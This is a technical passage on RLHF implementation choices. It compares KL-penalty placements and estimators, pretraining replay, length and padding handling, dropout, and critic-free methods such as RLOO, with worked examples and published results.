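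For PPO, Lin and colleagues compared model averaging with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 in TRL. A larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a clearly better trade-off. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that a KL penalty is a poor way to reduce the alignment tax. But Lin and colleagues tested replay only with rejection sampling, so we don't know whether averaging would also beat the pretraining mix in PPO.

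Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, replayed the model's own good answers instead of pretraining text. They grouped the PPO prompts by topic and kept the initial policy's highest-scoring answers in each group. They added a next-token loss on these answers with a coefficient of 0.01, and trained the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ for 100 PPO steps.

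They combined rehearsal with a new kind of reward model, which they call an advantage model. It estimates how much better an answer is than the expected answer to the same prompt, and its training discourages extreme scores. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's. One test used new PPO prompts, and the other used 1,704 examples from the SFT test data to detect forgetting:

| Training | New prompts: wins / losses | Forgetting test: wins / losses |
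|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 12.7% / 12.6% | 16.9% / 29.3% |
| PPO with the advantage model | 14.9% / 10.4% | 9.7% / 8.4% |
| PPO with the advantage model and rehearsal | 15.8% / 9.8% | 10.3% / 8.0% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. With the ordinary reward model, PPO made the policy clearly worse on the forgetting test. Switching to the advantage model fixed this without rehearsal. Adding rehearsal then increased the margin of wins over losses by only 1.1 points on that test and 1.5 points on new prompts. If the comparisons were independent, the standard errors of these gains would be about 1.5 and 1.4 points, so both gains could be due to chance. In this experiment, the advantage model reduced forgetting far more than rehearsal did.

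*VAPO* (2025) also adds a next-token loss on the model's own answers, here correct solutions to maths problems. Removing this loss lowered the score, but the loss is meant to help the model learn more from rare successes, so the result is little evidence about whether it preserves other abilities.

### The option in open codebases today

Nobody appears to have published an ablation of the pretraining mix in any of the five codebases. Xu and colleagues' version of DeepSpeed-Chat, which didn't use the mix, improved on the SFT model in chat. For ColossalChat, BestHub's *Build a ChatGPT‑Scale Open‑Source Model with ColossalAI’s End‑to‑End RLHF Pipeline* describes a pretraining loss in the PPO stage but doesn't compare training with and without it.

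Neither TRL nor OpenRLHF now has an option for adding pretraining loss to PPO. OpenDILab's trainer defaults to InstructGPT's decay rate of 0.992 for weight averaging, but its default pretraining loss coefficient is 0.

One obstacle is that many developers of open models can't get the original pretraining data, as Lin and colleagues point out. These developers could use public text instead, but it might not cover the same abilities, and OpenAI's results don't show how well it would work.

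A developer can find out whether a chat model needs the pretraining mix by running a few benchmarks before and after PPO, including tasks that the PPO prompts don't cover. If the scores fall, averaging the model's weights with those of the SFT model is the easiest fix to try first. The pretraining mix makes more sense if averaging lowers the reward too much and the developer has suitable text. In that case the tests should also cover truthfulness, especially for a small model.

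## Should the KL penalty go in the reward or in the loss?

OpenAI's three projects and both of TRL's PPO trainers subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO instead adds it to the loss as a separate term, and OpenRLHF 0.10.2 has a flag for doing the same. Either way, the code has to estimate the KL divergence from the tokens the policy sampled. There are several formulas for this, and the formula has to suit where the penalty goes, because one popular formula works in the loss but can push the policy in the wrong direction when used in the reward.

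### Three placements

The code can subtract $\beta k_t$ from each token's reward, or add up the log-ratios over the whole response and subtract the total once from the final score. In both cases the penalty is constant during the weight update, so no gradient flows through it and it affects the policy only by changing the advantages.

A loss term is different:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + \frac{\beta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big).$$

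Here the code computes the log-ratio with the current weights and differentiates the function $f$ directly. The table shows all three placements for the answer "It is Paris", with the critic's predictions held fixed and $f$ equal to half the squared log-ratio.

| Token | Advantage, penalty per token | Advantage, penalty once at the end | Advantage, penalty in the loss | Push from the loss term | Advantage plus push |
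|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| is | −0.4 | −0.45 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Paris | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| end marker | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

When the KL penalty is in the reward, GAE passes part of it back to earlier tokens. With a penalty per token, "Paris" gets its own bonus of 0.1 and half of the end marker's penalty of 0.2, so the two cancel. The loss term gives "Paris" only its own bonus. With a single penalty at the end, "It" receives an eighth of the total, and its share would be far smaller in a long answer.

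If the KL penalty is in the loss, the critic has to predict only the score, not future penalties as well. Advantage whitening rescales the penalty along with the score when the penalty is in the reward, but leaves it unchanged when it is in the loss, so a $\beta$ that works in one place may be wrong in the other.

### Three estimators and their gradients

Most code uses one of three estimators, which John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, compared in a 2020 blog post. With $k = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for a sampled token $y$, they are

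$$k_1 = k, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 k^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-k} - 1 + k.$$

$k_1$ is the plain log-ratio, which is unbiased but noisy. $k_2$ is less noisy and never negative, but slightly biased. $k_3$ is unbiased and never negative, which made it popular.

Low noise isn't guaranteed with $k_3$, though. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimated the divergence of a narrow bell curve from a wide one four times, using 10,000 samples each time. The standard deviation of $k_1$ was about 0.7 in every run, while $k_3$'s ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

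For training, the gradient matters more than the estimate. The usual target is the *reverse* KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's own tokens. For a single choice of token, its gradient is

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,k(y) = \sum_y k(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

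The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. We can compare each option with this target, assuming the tokens come from the current policy.

- **$k_1$ in the reward** gives the correct gradient. PPO multiplies each reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, so a reward of $-\beta k$ contributes exactly $-\beta$ times the expression above.
- **$k_1$ as a loss** does nothing on average. The reference model's term doesn't depend on the weights, so only $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)] = 0$ remains. This adds noise but no pull toward the reference model.
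- **$k_2$ as a loss** gives the correct gradient, because the derivative of $\tfrac12 k^2$ is $k\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$.
- **$k_3$ as a loss** gives the gradient of a different divergence. Its derivative is $(1 - e^{-k})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$, and since $e^{-k} = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, the average is

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

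This is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's tokens. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derived the results for all three losses four months before Liu and colleagues did, but it calls this divergence the reverse KL.

The same algebra shows that with $k_3$ in the reward, the average of $k_3\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Close to the reference model, the two gradients are almost equal, so the penalty's gradient nearly vanishes.

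### A check with two tokens

Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy now gives "yes" 0.8 and "no" 0.2.

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The policy has one adjustable number $z$, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no". The gradient of $k_2$ as a loss is therefore $0.8 \times 0.470 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times (-0.916) \times (-0.8) = 0.222$. Because the gradient is positive, training lowers the probability of "yes" toward 0.5, as it should.

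| Estimator | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 0.222 |
| $k_2$ | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| $k_3$ | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| $k_1$, with negative values set to zero | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Differentiating the two divergences directly gives 0.222 for the reverse one and 0.300 for the forward one, so the derivations hold.

Where the entries are negative, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. $k_3$ is larger for "no" than for "yes", so in the reward it penalizes "no" more, even though the policy already uses "no" too rarely. This doesn't happen for all probabilities. If the policy gives "yes" 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the gradient has the right sign but is 0.15 instead of 0.55. The default, $k_1$, is therefore the better choice for users of TRL's replacement trainer, which also offers $k_3$ in the reward.

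As a loss, $k_3$ does pull the policy back, but Tang and Munos argue that this is an accident. The term $e^{-k} - 1$ averages zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying it by any number would leave the average estimate unchanged but scale the gradient by that number. Halving it would give a gradient of 0.150 in the example.

The forward divergence also leads to a different final policy. If "yes" gets a reward of 1, "no" gets 0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy outputs "no" 0.005 percent of the time under the reverse penalty and 4.8 percent under the forward penalty.

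The gradients of $k_2$ and $k_3$ differ most on tokens where the policy's probability is far from the reference model's. When the policy gives a token 100 times the reference model's probability, the gradient multiplier is 4.6 with $k_2$ and only 0.99 with $k_3$. When the policy gives it a hundredth of the reference model's probability, the multipliers are −4.6 and −99. $k_3$ therefore corrects overused tokens only weakly, and it can produce huge updates when the policy happens to sample a token whose probability has fallen far below the reference model's.

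### Long responses and repeated updates

In a real response, an early token also affects how far the policy drifts later. Suppose an answer can begin with "Sure" or "No", and the policy's later words differ from the reference model's only after "Sure". With a per-token penalty in the reward, GAE passes the later penalties back to "Sure", which makes the policy less likely to choose it. A KL term in the loss moves the later words back toward the reference model but does not penalize "Sure" for leading to them. This is why Tang and Munos say that token-level losses give at best a partial gradient of the KL divergence for a whole response.

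Liu and colleagues prove that using $k_2$ as a loss is equivalent to using $k_1$ in the reward, but they treat the whole response as one action. The equivalence therefore doesn't hold exactly for code that applies $k_2$ to each token.

A KL penalty in the reward discourages long answers. If the policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, 100 more tokens add 5 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.25 points at $\beta = 0.05$. A loss term applied to each token doesn't penalize the decision to keep writing.

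After PPO's first gradient step on a batch, the sampled tokens come from an older policy. Suppose the old policy gave "yes" and "no" equal probabilities and the current one gives them 0.8 and 0.2, a larger change than one batch would normally produce. On the old samples, $k_2$ as a loss has a gradient of 0.41 instead of 0.22. Multiplying each token's term by the probability ratio $\rho_t$ corrects this, but Liu and colleagues report that common implementations leave it out. The gradient of $k_1$ as a loss becomes −0.30, which pushes the policy further from the old one.

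If the KL penalty is in the reward, PPO's importance ratio and clipping apply to it automatically, but its log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is fixed at the start of each batch. In this example, the old policy equals the reference model, so the penalty stays at zero until the next batch, whereas a KL term in the loss responds as soon as the policy changes.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each kind of KL term needs when the samples come from an older policy, and finds that GRPO's gradient is biased in this case. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes k3+, a loss with the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$, so it trains the policy exactly as $k_2$ does and only the logged number differs.

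### Fixed or adaptive coefficients

With a fixed $\beta$, how far the policy drifts from the reference model depends on how much score it can gain by drifting. An adaptive $\beta$ changes during training to keep the drift near a target, so it can partly compensate for a reward model with unusually wide or narrow scores.

The 2019 controller can lower $\beta$ too far early in training. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the KL divergence is far below its target, and the controller lowers $\beta$ by 2 percent per batch. After 100 such batches, $\beta$ is at 13 percent of its starting value, and raising it back would take about 100 batches with the KL divergence well above the target. If the policy suddenly starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, it could get much worse in that time.

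The KL target also has to suit the length of the answers. The default target in TRL's old trainer is six nats, which works out to 0.25 nats per token in a 24-token continuation but only 0.03 in a 200-token answer. According to Lecture 10 of the RLHF Book, the Open Instruct codebase now uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 and applies the KL penalty in the loss.

### Setting negative estimates to zero

Some code replaces every negative $k_t$ with zero before subtracting the penalty. In the two-token example, this clamping raises the average estimate from 0.193 to 0.376 but weakens the pull toward the reference model from 0.222 to 0.075. The pull weakens because clamping removes the bonus that $k_1$ normally gives for "no", which the policy chooses less often than the reference model does.

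Clamping can help if the code prevents the policy from ending its answer before a minimum length. Suppose the policy gives the end marker a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5, but the code forces another word. The policy's probability for that word is then typically a fifth of the reference model's, so $k_t$ is about −1.6. This negative value gives the policy a bonus for drifting toward an early stop, and clamping removes that bonus too.

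In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) compared several penalties on a chat model with a learned reward model. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In this case, the matrices amounted to 0.2 percent of the model's parameters. They put every penalty in the reward, with $\beta = 0.02$, and did three runs for each. The table shows how often a panel of OpenAI models preferred the trained model's answers after 100 steps to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 prompts.

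| Penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model, no PPO | 37.0% |
| $k_1$ | 46.7% |
| $k_1$, negative values set to zero | 47.5% |
| $k_2$ | 47.1% |
| $k_3$ | 49.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, negative values set to zero | 49.8% |
| None | 48.2% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with the average of their probabilities. Clamping $k_1$ had little effect here, gaining 0.8 points, or six or seven answers out of 805. The true KL divergence grew fastest with $k_3$ and with no penalty. This fits the derivation, in which $k_3$ in the reward hardly pulls the policy back toward the reference model. $k_2$ did slow the drift, which was unexpected given the two-token example.

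### The constraints in "Secrets of RLHF"

Zheng and colleagues call constraints on the policy the key factor in making PPO work. They tried four on their 7-billion-parameter chat model, again judging mainly by training curves:

| Constraint | Result |
|---|---|
| KL penalty per token in the reward, weight 0.05 | stable over long training |
| Entropy bonus | stable with the right settings, but a 10 percent change in its clipping threshold made training fail |
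| Probability ratios measured against the reference model instead of the previous policy | fluctuations late in training |
| Clipping the ratio in the policy loss, at several limits | little difference between limits, and less stable than the KL penalty |

With the KL penalty, the answers improved a lot while the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model stayed close to zero. Larger penalty weights kept the policy closer to the SFT model and led to lower rewards. Training still fluctuated somewhat at the start with every weight. Combining the KL penalty with ratios against the reference model removed this fluctuation, but the final policy was worse.

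Zheng and colleagues point out that Anthropic had earlier used a KL penalty weight of only 0.001 and found no significant effect. A developer could easily conclude from a test of such a weak penalty that the KL penalty doesn't matter.

The result for ratio clipping makes sense because clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from the SFT model. He, Qu and colleagues make the same distinction in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, describing clipping as a tool for stability and the KL penalty as protection against reward hacking.

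These experiments support using a KL penalty in chat training. They don't show whether it should go in the reward or in the loss, because every run with a penalty had it in the reward.

### Direct comparisons of placement

The direct comparisons come from training on problems with checkable answers. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems. They sampled five answers per problem and computed each answer's baseline from the rewards of the other four, instead of using a critic. They tried $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

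| Placement | Average gradient for a whole response | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | reverse KL | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | zero | unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | reverse KL minus token-level forward KL | partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in the loss | token-level forward KL | stable |

Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward gave better models than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored on average 6 percent higher on maths and 19 percent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16 and 4 percent higher, respectively. These are relative gains, averaged over three seeds.

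Part of the gap may come from differences in penalty strength. The same $\beta$ doesn't restrain the policy equally under two divergences, and a smaller $\beta$ improved the scores for both options. A fairer comparison would use the best $\beta$ for each option. Shah and colleagues measured forward KL and entropy during training, but neither measurement explained the difference.

They also put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss. By the algebra above, the forward-KL parts cancel and the correct gradient remains. In the two-token example, the sum is $-0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222$. This version trained well, beat $k_3$ in the loss alone, and did best of all the versions on the science questions. This is good evidence that the wrong gradient, and not just $k_3$'s noise, caused the collapse when $k_3$ was only in the reward.

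But Sun and colleagues also put $k_3$ in the reward, and their runs didn't collapse. Their $\beta$ was at most 40 percent of Shah and colleagues' values, and a penalty with the wrong gradient does less harm when it is small. Their runs were also short, and they used LoRA, which limits how much the model can change.

Liu and colleagues compared only loss terms. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO on about 7,300 maths problems, taking one update per batch so that the samples always came from the current policy. All penalties had $\beta = 0.5$. The scores are averages over several benchmarks:

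| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| $k_1$ as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| $k_2$ as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| $k_3$ as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, $k_1$ as a loss performed much like no penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter run, the policy even ended further from the reference model than it did with no penalty, probably because of the added noise. Liu and colleagues prefer $k_2$ to $k_3$ because it kept the policy closer to the reference model and made training steadier, though its scores were slightly lower. Both $k_2$ and $k_3$ reduced performance a lot at this high $\beta$. Liu and colleagues recommend $k_1$ in the reward just as highly as $k_2$, based on the proof, but did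 not include it in their experiments.

For PPO on a chat model, the best-supported choice is therefore the old one, $k_1$ per token in the reward. It has the correct gradient, works with PPO's reuse of samples, and did best in the one experiment that compared placements. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* calls PPO's handling of the KL constraint ad hoc, but its own algorithm reached about the same reward as PPO. $k_2$ is the better choice for developers who want the penalty in the loss, and Liu and colleagues say OpenRLHF has adopted it. None of these studies tested both placements with a critic and a learned reward model, where the critic's errors could affect the result.

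### Can training do without KL?

DAPO is one of the recipes for reasoning models that dropped the KL penalty. Shah and colleagues cite it for the argument that removing the penalty lets the model explore more and saves memory, since there is no reference model to run.

The maths results above support this. Liu and colleagues' models did far better without an effective penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, it also did best without one. The penalty helped when the samples came from a policy several updates old, as happens when generation and training run in parallel. Some of these runs were unstable without the penalty but stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, at a $\beta$ of only 0.005.

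A learned reward model, unlike a program that checks answers, is reliable only on the kinds of text it has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the policy within that range. The best policy under a reverse-KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

We can use this formula to work out which reward model flaws a given $\beta$ protects against. Suppose the reward model scores a strange kind of answer 5 points too high, and the reference model would write such an answer with probability $e^{-100}$. Switching to it adds about 100 nats of KL, so it raises the objective only if $\beta$ is below 0.05. If the switch adds only 10 nats, it raises the objective at any $\beta$ below 0.5. The usual coefficients therefore protect against bizarre text much better than against small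 changes, such as a more flattering tone, that the reference model already produces now and then.

In most experiments with learned reward models, some restraint on the policy was necessary. Without a KL penalty, Ziegler and colleagues' policy stopped writing sentences, and Fu and colleagues' runs with raw scores failed at a $\beta$ of 0.005. The clearest exception is *Nemotron-Cascade*, whose training stayed stable without a KL penalty when it used a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

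Sun and colleagues' model also did well without a penalty, winning 48.2 percent of comparisons. But its KL divergence grew to six times that of the run with $k_1$, and it wrote longer answers. When asked for short biographies, it averaged 218 tokens instead of 171, and 38.4 percent of its facts were correct instead of 39.4. Some of its wins may therefore reflect the judges' preference for longer answers. LoRA probably also restrained the policy, and Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to check whether a model with all its weights trained would behave the same way.

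Across their runs, win rates were highest at a true KL divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token and dropped significantly above that range. A developer who trains without the penalty should still measure the divergence regularly and stop before it gets too large. This requires the reference model only for occasional checks, so most of the memory savings remain.

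## Do details outside the five disputes matter more?

Two codebases can agree on all five disputed choices and still train very different chat models. One may penalize unfinished answers while the other ignores them, or one may leave dropout on. Developers rarely advertise such details as tricks. Large differences can also come from things outside the PPO code, such as the preference data.

### Answers that never end

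The code cuts off any response that reaches a maximum length, even if the policy hasn't finished. Huang and colleagues point out that an unfinished response has no well-defined score, because the reward model is trained to score responses only at the end marker. If the code scores an unfinished response at its last token, the score may have little to do with quality.

The usual remedy is a fixed penalty. Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code and found that it gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. They kept the −1 in their later work on Reddit summaries. Ivison and colleagues give a score of about −10 to chat answers that reach the 1,024-token limit.

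A large penalty for unfinished answers can weaken the rest of the training signal through advantage whitening. Suppose a batch has 64 answers and, for simplicity, each answer's score is its advantage. Sixty finished answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and four unfinished ones get −10. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then 2.6, so whitening shrinks the differences among the finished answers to 38 percent of their original size. With a penalty of −1, the standard deviation stays at about 1.

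A developer can instead mask unfinished answers, leaving them out of the policy loss. This makes sense if the length limit is arbitrary and the answers might have been good. But the policy then gets no direct signal to stop earlier, and if many answers hit the limit, little of the batch is left to train on.

Setting the advantages of an unfinished answer to zero should have the same effect, because a zero advantage produces a zero gradient, but the code has to do this after whitening. With a batch mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whitening turns a zero into −0.6, and the update lowers the probability of every token in the answer. A KL penalty in the loss also still affects these tokens unless the code masks it too.

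Neither Huang and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues compare runs with and without the penalty. Ivison and colleagues list four other PPO implementations, none of which has it, so training can evidently work without it. According to Hugging Face's documentation, TRL's replacement trainer logs the number of end markers, which helps users notice when the model stops ending its answers.

### When padding and the end marker share a token

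Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the code adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. GPT-2 has no padding token, so many developers reuse the end marker. Huang and colleagues advise against this because code for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ignores padding in its loss. It then also ignores the real end marker, so the SFT model may never learn to stop, and the policy starts PPO with the same problem.

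Using the same token for padding and the end marker can also change the score. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and reads the reward model's output one position earlier. If the two share a token, the search stops at the end marker, and the code reads the output at the last word. For the Reddit summary in the critic example, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

Other padding details hardly matter. Generation needs padding on the left, whereas reward models usually train with padding on the right. This difference in padding side changed the average score of Huang and colleagues' largest reward model by only 0.0005 when the attention mask was adjusted.

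Mistakes in the mask itself can do much more damage. DeepSpeed's code for BLOOM models applied the same transformation to the attention mask twice, and scores in DeepSpeed-Chat failed to converge. *Fix attention mask handling in the Hybrid Engine Bloom flow* removed the duplicate, and the scores converged. A user could easily have blamed such a failure on the reward scale or the KL coefficient.

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that scored batches incorrectly. A simple test is to check that five identical texts in a batch get identical scores. The article also mentions a tokenizer that cut off the last tokens of a text. This could remove the end marker, where the reward model's output matters most.

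### A disputed line in DeepSpeed-Chat

The GitHub user CZH-THU reported a possible error of this kind in *Compute_rewards in PPO*, issue 996 in Microsoft's DeepSpeedExamples repository. CZH-THU disputes where DeepSpeed-Chat adds the reward model's score to the per-token rewards.

The function first sets `start` to the prompt length minus one, because the first entry in the reward array belongs to the second token of the text. It then counts the response tokens that the mask marks as real and computes

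$$\texttt{ends} = \texttt{start} + \text{count} + 1.$$

Finally, it takes the entries from `start` up to, but not including, `ends`, and adds the score to the last of them.

Suppose the prompt has three tokens, so `start` is 2, and the policy answers "It is Paris", followed by the end marker and two padding tokens. The result depends on whether the mask counts the end marker:

| Array index | Token | Mask with a separate padding token | Mask with a shared token |
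|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | It | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | is | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Paris | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | end marker | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | padding | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | padding | 0 | 0 |
| Count | | 4 | 3 |
| `ends` | | 7 | 6 |
| Position of the score | | 6, the first padding token | 5, the end marker |

With a separate padding token, the report is right that the score is placed one position too late. With a shared token, the score is placed correctly because the extra 1 in the formula makes up for the missing end marker. The placement is also correct if the answer fills the maximum length, because the array then ends at the last token.

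The late position does less harm than one might expect, because GAE carries the score back to the real tokens. Let $v$ be the critic's prediction just before the padding token, and ignore any KL term there. The end marker's advantage then changes by

$$-(1-\lambda)\,(R - v).$$

With a score of 2 and $v = 1$, the error is −0.05 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and zero at $\lambda = 1$. DeepSpeed-Chat's critic also starts as a copy of the reward model, so its output at the end marker, $v$, initially equals the score. The error therefore starts at zero and grows only if $v$ changes.

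The shared token causes a different problem if the policy loss uses the same mask. The loss then leaves out the end marker, so PPO never directly adjusts the probability of stopping at that point. This could matter more than the position of the score. It is unclear whether DeepSpeed-Chat's developers have changed the line.

A safer design passes the position explicitly. The *get_rewards_ppo* function in PyTorch's torchtune library takes the indexes of the non-padded predictions as input instead of computing them from a count.

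The code in the issue also shows that DeepSpeed-Chat, by default, clips the score to a fixed range and, as OpenAI did, includes the KL penalty in the reward for each token.

### Dropout and outdated predictions

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. This is a problem in PPO because the same model gives the same token a different probability on each pass. The ratio $\rho_t$ should be exactly 1 at the first gradient step, but with dropout it compares two different random versions of the policy.

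Suppose dropout adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each log-probability. The difference between two passes then has a standard deviation of 0.21. About a third of the ratios fall outside 0.8 to 1.2 before any weight has changed, and PPO will clip some of these tokens because of the noise alone.

The KL penalty also becomes noisy, but this matters less. If the errors are independent, they add up to about 1 nat over 50 tokens, which changes the reward by about 0.05 points at $\beta = 0.05$.

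Huang and colleagues turn dropout off in all three training stages, and OpenAI's 2019 code turned it off for the policy. A typical DeepSpeed-Chat launch command turns off the policy's dropout with a flag, so a user who omits the flag may train with dropout on. Checking PPO's probability ratios at the first step of a batch would reveal the problem.

The ratio can also differ from 1 because the stored predictions are out of date. To save time, Ivison and colleagues tried sampling 512 responses at once and training on eight minibatches of 64. They computed all the log-probabilities and critic values before the first minibatch, as most PPO code does, and training became severely unstable. The critic's loss didn't fall fast enough for the advantages to be reliable.

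They fixed this by recomputing the log-probabilities and values just before each minibatch, so PPO's clipping never takes effect. The faster setup took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average benchmark score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling 256 prompts at a time, with four responses per prompt, took 32 hours and scored 61.4.

Several passes over each batch also destabilized their training, so they used one. Both of TRL's trainers default to four, which worked for most of Huang and colleagues' runs on short summaries. But a developer who moves from summaries to chat may have to change this setting before any of the disputed ones.

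### Averaging over tokens or responses

The policy loss has one term per token. The code can average these terms within each response and then across responses, or over all tokens in the batch. Lambert's lecture on implementation gives a token average for PPO and a response average for GRPO, and warns that the choice matters.

Suppose a batch has one good answer of 4 tokens and one bad answer of 16:

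| Averaging | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Long answer's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within each response, then across responses | 0.125 | 0.031 | 50% |
| Over all tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 80% |

If the loss is averaged within each response first, each token in a bad answer is penalized less as the answer gets longer, so the policy can reduce the per-token penalty by writing more. Averaging over all tokens in the batch instead makes long answers have the most influence on the update.

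The hardware can also change the averaging. The same code produces the token average when both answers are on one GPU, but the response average when they are on different GPUs, if each GPU averages over its own tokens and the two gradients are combined with equal weight. To get the same result in both cases, the code has to divide by the number of tokens across all GPUs.

### Simpler algorithms without a critic

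*Back to Basics* questions whether chat training needs most of PPO, because training starts from an SFT model that already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, a LLaMA-based SFT model put about 60 percent of the probability on a single token and over 90 percent on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. The paper argues that updates should therefore be less noisy than for a robot that starts with random behavior, so PPO's protections against noise may be unnecessary.

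The team, mostly from Cohere, trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH). They trained LLaMA 7B only on the dialogues. The reward models were trained on 93,000 comparisons of summaries and 112,000 of dialogues.

On average, PPO's clipping affected less than 5 percent of the loss in each batch. Turning off both this clipping and value-loss clipping had no meaningful effect on the reward. This result depends on the policy changing little within a batch, since each batch was used for only two gradient steps.

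They also trained the LLaMA model with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward improved with each increase. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's errors no longer bias the update.

Next, they simplified the algorithm in steps. Vanilla policy gradient (Vanilla PG) sets $\lambda$ to 1 and removes clipping and the probability ratio but keeps the critic. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and replaces the critic with a moving average of past rewards.

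REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of response $i$ minus the KL penalty for the whole response. Four responses with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get advantages of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

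GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the human-written summaries or the preferred answers in the dialogue data. The table shows how often it preferred the model:

| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla PG | yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
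| RLOO, $k=2$ | no | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, $k=4$ | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | no | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Most of the improvement from PPO to REINFORCE came before the critic was removed. Moving from PPO to Vanilla PG, which still has a critic, raised the win rate by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Moving from there to REINFORCE, which has no critic, added only 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0. With about 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so these smaller gains could be due to chance. RLOO had larger gains, but it used two or four times as many responses per prompt.

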